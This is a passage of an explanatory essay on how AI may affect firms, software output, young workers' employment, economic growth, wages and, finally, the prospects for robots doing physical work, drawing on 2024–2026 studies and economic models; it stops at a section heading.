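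Existing products are still far from being drop-in workers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which lets anyone in a Slack channel give Claude an assignment. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* reports that when Ethan Mollick's team used it, Claude was as capable as ever, but nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator. It took orders from everyone and produced a lot of material, with confusing results. Better instructions might help, but writing them is a kind of redesign, which a drop-in worker is supposed to make unnecessary.

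Competition could also shorten the process, because a new firm has no old workflow to change. Tawil cites an experiment in which start-ups chosen at random for training on uses of AI earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others. If firms like these take customers from established ones, work can move to AI even if the older firms never reorganise. This is more likely in software or marketing than in hospitals and courts, where newcomers face the same licensing rules as everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of "decades" therefore seems more plausible for regulated professions than for all computer-based work.

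### Competence and coordination

A firm could also have thousands of excellent AI workers that don't work well together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish competence at particular tasks from coordination, the ability to work productively with others. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

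L is the firm's competence and y is its workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. If y is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information in hand-offs. The most productive size for a firm is then 1.75/(1−y) − 1 workers, which is 6 workers when y is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. If y is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

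The example also shows how a team can outperform an AI that beats each of its members. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, so each person alone rates only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each task and rates 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would beat every individual but still be less competent than the team. Adding copies of it wouldn't help, since they would all have the same weaknesses.

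Some evidence suggests that real teams gain in this way. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, describes a test of 100 people in six fields. Pairs with complementary strengths scored 32% higher than random pairs.

Competence and coordination give AI two thresholds to cross, and they affect jobs differently. If AI's competence improves but its coordination doesn't, it replaces people gradually within mixed firms. In one of the paper's simulations, raising AI competence from 3 to 3.4 smoothly reduces the number of human specialists in a mixed team from 4.58 to zero. If AI is already competent and its coordination improves, little changes until all-AI firms outcompete human ones. In that simulation, all 12 specialists lose their places at once.

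AI appears to be well short of the second threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of language-model agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks because of conflicting aims, lost context or faulty verification. Those tests date from 2025, but OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems also found it hard to make them divide up the work. 新智元 reports that AI teams have measured between 0.48 and 0.68 on a scale where the threshold is 1. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model is still a reason for caution about the employment figures below, because employment could be steady whether AI was far from the second threshold or just short of it.

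### What adoption surveys measure

The share of firms that report using AI in a regular US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI, though adoption of new technology often speeds up partway through.

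Tawil points out that a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A shop owner who occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot gives the same answer as a bank that runs thousands of agents. The survey could therefore miss a large change in how much work firms hand over, if most of that change happened in firms that already used AI.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, an interview published by Lorica (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech argues that large firms have an advantage because much of the cost of adoption is fixed. If connecting an agent to a firm's records costs $500,000, that adds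 $5 to each task for a firm with 100,000 tasks and $5,000 for a firm with 100.

AI may be helping these firms even though their profits are flat. Some may still be paying set-up costs, and competition may force others to pass their savings on to customers. But workers report much larger benefits for themselves than for their employers. Entrepreneur en Español's *La IA no está haciendo más productivas a las empresas* describes a survey of 6,000 people who do digital work. Three quarters said AI made them more productive, and they estimated that it saved about 11 hours a week. Only 13% said it had significantly improved their organisation's performance.

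People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so the 11 hours may be too high. But Mollick hears similar accounts from executives, who describe teams of two or three people that have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole has not sped up and other departments struggle to handle the teams' output.

### More code, but how much more software?

Software is the best place to study this gap, because firms have adopted AI heavily and their systems record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review). The company put no limit on spending on AI tools,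 so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would achieve.

It reached the target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase began when each developer started using AI and grew with use, which suggests that AI caused much of it.

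The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that builds up over time. Gains were much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). Large firms often have old systems, so this may partly explain why a good tool has little effect on a company's total output.

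Reviewing became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, covering 84% of pull requests by the end. Developers undid more changes than before, but the share undone did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though the measure can miss defects that take months to appear.

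Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and followed the work from written code to working software. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks that reached working software did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

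A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, extends the comparison to users.

| Study | Close to the automated step | Further along |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer up 2.09-fold | Share reviewed by a person down from 89% to 68% |
| Chen and Stratton | Lines of code up 30% | No significant rise in completed tasks |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity up by as much as 180% | Releases up 30%, with no matching rise in downloads |

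The effect gets smaller at steps further from the one AI has taken over, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. Faster review would move the bottleneck to testing, or to deciding what to build. The last constraint is demand, because doubling the number of apps doesn't double the time people have to use them. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a better version of a program may serve the same number of users, but they suggest that much of the extra code isn't reaching anyone new.

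The position of the automated steps matters as well as their number. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which a firm can fully automate "chains" of neighbouring steps. Work has to go back to a person only once if AI can do four steps in a row, but four times if those steps alternate with human ones. Automating review could therefore bring larger gains than speeding up coding further, because it would join two automated steps. The company He and colleagues studied had begun to automate review, but AI reviewers may miss the same mistakes that AI coders make.

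These studies end in spring 2026, before the best current models were released. Better agents might produce code that needs less review, or they might just produce more code.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers have so far been able to attribute little change in total employment to AI. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents had no significant effect on the number of people a firm employs, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is less precise, and could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%.

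The best-known evidence of harm is about people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Its August 2026 update put employment in the highly exposed group 19% below where it would have been if it had followed the other group, up from 15% in July 2025, according to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. More experienced workers showed no such gap. The change came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.

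The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. The 19% is the gap between these two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of jobs that disappeared. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but they don't claim to have proved one. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) describes the other explanations they tested. Higher interest rates could have hit the same industries, but the gap remained when they allowed for this and kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remained when they left out technology firms and computing occupations. A correction after the pandemic hiring boom doesn't fit well either, because exposed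 young workers were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Other results weaken the case. The gap narrows when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In an analysis summarised in Klement's *Graduating in the age of AI*, Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau also finds that employment in the most exposed industries has fallen among people aged 22 to 24 but not among older workers. However, Tucker traces part of the decline to the pandemic.

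The effects of remote work are particularly hard to separate from those of AI, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Firms might be hiring fewer beginners because they are hard to train remotely. The Stanford gap persists after an adjustment for remote work. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work. Either explanation could produce that relationship, so part of the fall that people blame on AI may be due to remote work.

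Fairlie and Wu's main finding is more reassuring. In the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result.

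This is compatible with the Stanford gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the payroll records for programmers. The effect on unemployment could also be too small to detect. If a quarter of graduates normally enter exposed jobs, a tenth of those openings vanish, and half the people affected find other work, graduate unemployment would rise by only 1.25 percentage points.

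Survey evidence also suggests that few workers have lost jobs to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, commissioned in the summer by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% said AI had brought them a promotion or other advancement. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and 3% of the sample is fewer than 40 people. Workers may also not know why an employer let them go, and the survey can't count jobs that firms never advertised.

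In Imas and colleagues' model, firms can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, so when AI reaches the average person's ability, everyone keeps their job but specialists' pay falls by 30%. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before employment. So far, however, young workers in the Stanford data have seen fewer jobs and little change in pay. One likely reason for the difference is that wages in the model adjust freely, whereas real employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries.

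If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they may run short of people who can check AI's work, because people usually become good reviewers by doing the junior work that firms are now giving to AI. The software studies found that experienced reviewers were already the bottleneck.

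## What would automating computer-based work do to output, wages and employment?

Total employment has hardly changed so far, but AI systems still do only a small part of computer-based work. Economists disagree about what would happen if they did much more. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, while Epoch AI thinks that fully automating remote work would probably make the US economy ten times larger. The estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how far abundant, cheap remote work can make up for a shortage of other work, such as nursing or roofing.

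Economists measure the second of these, how easily one kind of work can replace another, by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output, while above 1 firms can largely make up for a shortage of one kind by using more of the other. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with two industries. Machines made farming far more productive, but people need only so much food, so farming shrank to 1% or 2% of the US economy. In Britain, by contrast, powered looms made textiles cheaper to produce, and textiles became a larger part of the economy.

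### A hundred times as much remote work

Epoch AI's estimate uses a standard production function, a formula that relates what an economy produces to the work that goes into it:

Y = [aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, and a is the weight of remote work. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If R and N both start at 1, so does Y.

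Epoch AI estimates that people can do 34% of tasks remotely, so it sets a at 0.34. It then supposes that AI systems multiply R by 100 or more and that half of the displaced remote workers move to other work. These workers make up 17% of the workforce and join the 66% already doing such work, so N rises to about 1.26.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output becomes 1 / (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9. The remote term is close to zero, so output depends almost entirely on other work. With an elasticity of 10, r is 0.9, and the same inputs give an output of about 31. The table adds some elasticities in between. Its last two columns assume that each kind of work earns what one more unit of it would add to output.

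| Elasticity | Output | Pay for other work | Share of income going to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 89% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 66% |
| 4 | 26 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 | 31 | 1.4 | 4% |

People who do other work gain in every row, and they gain most at the intermediate elasticities. They receive almost all income at the lowest elasticity, but there is little extra output to share. Output is enormous at the highest elasticity, but nearly all of it goes to the owners of the AI systems.

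The number of AI workers affects output far more in the lower rows than in the upper ones. If R rose a thousandfold, output would still be 1.9 at an elasticity of 0.5, but about 300 at an elasticity of 10. If a chip shortage limited the increase to tenfold, output would be 1.8 and 4, respectively.

Epoch AI calculates that the economy would have to grow by more than 7% a year to double within a decade, and by more than 25% a year to increase tenfold. It considers the high-elasticity case more likely and calls an elasticity of 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound. It takes that value from studies of how easily other goods can replace food, on the grounds that few things are harder to replace.

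### The case for a high elasticity

Epoch AI's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Between late 2019 and the spring of 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, and GDP fell by about 9%. Millions of people had stopped working, which may account for most of the fall. Epoch AI argues that output would have dropped much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the formula to the data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against trusting the exact number.

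But most people who went home during the pandemic kept doing the same jobs. Accountants did their accounting from home, and nurses still went to the hospital. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about where people can do their work than about whether more accounting can make up for less nursing. Epoch AI accepts that the share of work people can do remotely may be larger than it seemed, but argues that automation would have a very large effect either way. It would, but the effect would be nowhere near thirtyfold. If half of all work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would roughly triple.

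The other evidence concerns skilled and unskilled labour, which Epoch AI uses as a stand-in for remote and other work. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024) combined the published estimates, corrected for journals favouring certain results, and found an average elasticity of 4, with a lower bound of 2. However, an earlier working paper by the same four economists, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, used a similar set of studies and put the US figure between 0.6 and 0.9. In Epoch AI's formula, moving from 0.75 to 4 raises output from about 3 to 26. Because the estimate changes so much with the method, it doesn't firmly support either answer.

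Skill is also an imperfect stand-in for whether work is computer-based. Surgeons are highly skilled but work in person, while many call-centre staff could work remotely and don't need a degree.

Even an accurate estimate of today's elasticity might not be enough to predict the effect of a very large increase in remote work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to Epoch AI's essay, points out that an average across the whole economy can hide a bottleneck. Suppose remote work could easily replace most other work, but a tenth of all work still had to be done in person and had an elasticity of 0.5 with everything else. Small increases in remote work would look very productive, but output could never rise more than tenfold unless more people did that in-person work. The changes observed in the pandemic and the wage studies were far smaller than a hundredfold, so they can't rule out such a bottleneck.

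### Weak links

Many economists expect bottlenecks of this kind to be common. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls them weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his best-known example, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because a seal failed, although most of its parts worked. Jones also notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

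The large gains therefore come late in the process of automation. Automating half of all work would double output if machines did that work at almost no cost, the elasticity were 0.5 and the people on the remaining work stayed where they were. Under the same assumptions, automating 90% would multiply output by 10, and automating 99% by 100. So Jones expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

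Jones and Tonetti test this reasoning against the past in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that a firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. A three-point advantage lowers the relative cost of a task by about a quarter in ten years. According to a Princeton summary of a talk on the research (2026), this kind of automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

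Some economists' forecasts are modest by the standards of AI developers. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become visible after 2100. In the fastest case these economists consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

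The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, and objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. If one step slows production, a firm may eliminate it, as digital cameras eliminated developing film. This objection works for particular products but is less convincing for the economy as a whole, because patients will still need nursing and houses will still need roofs. A more serious problem is that the comparison with past machines may understate how quickly savings build up once AI takes over a task. The cost of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen 13-fold a year, which is a far larger advantage over people than three percentage points.

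Epoch AI's pessimistic bound is close to the standard value in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which is an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Korinek and colleagues report that Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower one. Research on a related elasticity, how easily machines and buildings replace labour, also suggests a low value. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, reviewed 3,186 estimates and found that the published average of 0.9 fell to 0.3 after corrections. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for tasks range from below 1 to above it, so the question is open. For a change as large as full automation, though, the bottleneck argument seems stronger than the evidence from the pandemic. As long as physical work needs people, it is more credible that the economy would grow to two or three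 times its present size than to thirty times.

### A formula that gives less than 1%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asks the narrower question of how much AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP) within ten years, given the tasks firms are likely to use it for. TFP is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving on one task raises the economy's TFP in proportion to that task's share of spending. The gain is then roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each.

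Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) uses the same formula and gets a result ten times larger. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
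| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The first row accounts for nearly half of the gap. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly shorten particular tasks. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that looked at the abilities each job requires and found that AI could affect about 60% of jobs.

Both estimates of profitability start from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in only 23% of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu uses that figure, while Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. To estimate savings, Acemoglu averages two experiments, one on customer-service staff and one on professional writing. Aghion and Bunel add a third, in which programmers worked 56% faster.

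AI prices have since fallen much faster than either calculation allows for. If AI became profitable for every exposed task, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of 2.9%, and Aghion and Bunel's would give 13.7%. But the cost of checking AI's work could keep the profitable share well below 100%. The savings estimates also come from experiments in which early chatbots assisted people. An agent that did a whole task alone might save 90%. Even if AI saved that much and was profitable for every exposed task, Acemoglu's estimate of how many tasks are exposed would keep the gain below 10%. His forecast depends most on the assumption that AI is useful for only a fifth of the economy.

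Acemoglu has not changed his view much. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate that AI will add 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, including the effect of extra investment. In October 2026, Business Today reported that he still expected about 1.5%, though he called the number a guesstimate. He thinks AI can automate simple office tasks but will take longer to automate work that requires judgement and social skills. AI's current results on real projects partly support this view, but they are improving quickly.

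Other economists get results between these extremes. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises a study that applies Acemoglu's approach to separate industries. The study projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker in countries such as the United States, which have large finance and technology industries, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. Aghion and Bunel also estimate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if its boost matched that of electricity in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched that of the digital boom around 2000.

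None of these figures contradicts Epoch AI's. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, and Epoch AI examined what happens after AI has taken over a third of all tasks. Someone could accept Acemoglu's forecast for the next decade and still expect the economy to double eventually.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues put both the small and the large forecasts into one model of the US economy. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62% of workers. It affects the remaining workers, such as builders, cleaners and drivers, indirectly through prices, wages and competition for jobs.

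The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how disruptive it is. The table lists the main assumptions for the start of 2030.

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
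| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affected 14% of tasks and firms used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of the company that develops Claude.

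In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all work, and the cost of that work falls by 36%. A formula like Acemoglu's gives a TFP increase of about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, more than TFP, because AI makes investment more profitable, which increases the stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers) by 13.8%.

The results below are also for the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with a baseline in which AI has no effect and GDP grows 2% a year.

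| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
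| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, income per person would double about every five years if growth continued at the 2030 rate. But nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, and overall unemployment would be higher than after the 2008 financial crisis. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would fall by 15 percentage points in a few years.

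Even this scenario, in which AI does about half of all cognitive work in 2030, is milder than some developers' forecasts. Musk, for example, expects AI to outdo people at nearly all digital work by the end of 2027. If he were right and firms adopted it quickly, the effects could be larger than any in the table.

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. In August 2026, they also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6%, very close to the gain in the substantial scenario. This shows what the public's expectations imply, but it isn't evidence that those expectations are correct.

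How far automation would lower wages rather than eliminate jobs is one of the least certain results. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages move halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would be employed, but they say economists have no agreed figure for this speed. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, cognitive pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI and unemployment would be 24%. The payroll data fit slow adjustment better, because jobs for young workers have become scarcer while their pay has changed little. However, Korinek and colleagues expect employers to cut pay more readily after a large and permanent shock, as some did in 2009 and 2020.

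The model leaves out several things that could make the real outcome worse for workers. In the model, a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's wage, and nobody else loses a job because unemployed people spend less. But AI also hardly speeds up scientific discovery in the model, and Korinek and colleagues think they have probably understated that benefit. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

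Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Today's calm employment figures are therefore compatible with all three.

### When do wages rise?

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Automation usually raises output per worker and lowers the labour share, so its effect on pay depends on which changes more. In the extreme scenario, total labour income ends up only 0.5% above the no-AI path, while income from capital is 81% higher. The average wage is still 9.7% higher, but mainly because labour income is divided among about 8% fewer workers.

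Wages rise most for work that AI makes more valuable but cannot do. If AI produces building designs at almost no cost, more people can afford to build, and demand for builders rises. This is why wages outside office work rise by a third in the extreme scenario. Displaced office workers could compete for those jobs, but they move into them slowly. Before AI, only about one in seven people who found work moved between office work and other work, and Korinek and colleagues assume that switching becomes harder when many people try it at once.

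New tasks can also give work back to people. From 1947 to 1987, new kinds of work appeared in the United States about as fast as machines took over old ones, but from 1987 to 2017 they appeared only half as fast. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks. If one new task appeared for every two that AI automated, and capital were plentiful, the labour share in that scenario would be about 57% instead of 49%. According to MIT, Acemoglu worries that nobody yet knows what the new tasks would be.

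How much workers gain from automation depends on how readily the supply of capital expands. In standard models of the long run, investors keep adding machines until the return on each dollar invested falls back to normal, so the savings from automation go to workers as higher wages. In the short run, machines are scarce, so their owners can charge more and workers get less. Korinek and colleagues measure how readily capital expands by how much the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1%.

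| Growth in capital for a 1% rise in its rental price | GDP in the extreme scenario | Average wage in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (standard assumption) | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

They chose 3% partly because companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it in a year or two. The continuing shortage of AI chips and the difficulty of powering data centres are reasons to take the first row seriously.

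Mediocre AI can be worse for wages than excellent AI. When a system takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the system's owner, however little the firm saves. Cheaper goods and higher demand for other work can make up for the loss only if the saving is large. Economists call automation with small savings "so-so" automation. In the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula implies that the average wage would fall if AI cut the cost of the work it does by only 18% instead of 36%. In one example from the paper, AI is highly disruptive but only moderately productive, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, while labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

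### Some work, but at what wage?

A common reassurance is that comparative advantage will always leave people something to do. Even if AI is better at everything, its lead is bigger at some tasks than at others, and people can specialise where it is smallest. Korinek and colleagues use a version of this rule in their model, where firms assign each task to either a machine or a person, depending on which does it at lower cost.

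Suppose an AI agent costs $2 an hour, writes summaries ten times as fast as a person, and transcribes music twice as fast. It can do the work of an hour of human summarising for 20 cents, and of an hour of human transcribing for $1. People should therefore transcribe music, and firms will hire them to do it, but for no more than $1 an hour.

The argument implies that a person is always worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be below the legal minimum or too low to cover the rent. In either case, the person has no job in practice.

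A chip shortage would protect people's pay. If it raised the price of an agent to $50 an hour, the same person could earn up to $25 an hour transcribing music. This protection would weaken as the shortage eased. People whose work AI cannot do at all are in a much stronger position, because the price of an agent doesn't limit what they can charge.

### If machines can do the physical work too

Most of the reassuring results so far assume that people will still do the physical work. In Epoch AI's formula, multiplying remote work by 100 while other work barely grows raises output to between 1.9 and 31 times its original level, depending on the elasticity. If robots also multiplied other work by 100, output would rise 100-fold at every elasticity, because neither kind of work would be scarce. Land, energy and raw materials, which the formula leaves out, would then probably become the bottlenecks.

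In the published version of *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers machines that can perform every task a person can. US economic growth has held steady at about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that growth would accelerate with such machines, but he still expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

If robots could do physical work too, displaced office staff would lose the jobs they are expected to move into. In the extreme scenario, other wages rise 34% because builders and drivers are scarce, and robots would end that scarcity. The price of a robot's time would then limit a builder's pay, just as the price of an agent's time limits a transcriber's. Extra capital raises wages when people must work alongside the machines, but it would no longer do so if machines could do every task, because they would compete with people instead. Wages could stay high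 for work that customers want a person to do. Otherwise, people's incomes would depend increasingly on what they own or what governments pay them.

The order of events therefore matters a lot to workers. If AI automates office work many years before robots can do physical work, people will have time to retrain, and manual work may pay unusually well in the meantime. But higher pay would also make robots more attractive to employers. If wages for manual work rose by 34%, a robot that had cost 30% more than the worker it could replace would become cheaper than the worker, even if the robot hadn't improved.

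## Could robots take over physical work soon afterwards?

Displaced office staff can move into manual jobs only until robots can do those jobs. When that happens depends on how soon robots can cope with unfamiliar places and how fast factories can then build them. Researchers have begun to measure how well robots handle unfamiliar places, mostly in simulation. Estimates of how fast factories could build robots rely largely on calculation, because no economy has yet made robots without human workers.

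### Why physical skill has lagged

Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes. No comparable record exists of the force people use in physical tasks, such as how hard they grip a wet glass, and video shows only the movement. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give this shortage of data as one reason to expect AI to automate thinking before manual work.

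Practice is also slow and expensive for robots. A developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once and throw away the failures. A robot arm repeating a one-minute task can make at most 1,440 attempts a day, while its gears wear and someone has to put the objects back. Mistakes can also break things or injure people. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers ran a door-opening robot more slowly in real rooms than in simulation, for safety.

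Even measuring how good a robot is takes a long time. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists conditions that vary from place to place, including camera angle, instruction wording, table height and the starting position of each object. Ten versions of each of those four would give 10,000 combinations. At two minutes a trial, testing one task in all of them would take two weeks without a break.

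Developers often take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. It learns to predict the operator's next movements from the camera images and a written instruction. The model produces a short burst of movements, the robot carries them out, and the model uses new camera images to produce the next burst. In one set-up in *Foresight* (2026), each burst had 100 steps and a whole attempt took 12 bursts. Developers can add practice in simulation, which is quick and avoids damage, but simulated objects don't look or behave exactly like real ones. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that robots trained on such recordings can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

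### Results in unfamiliar places

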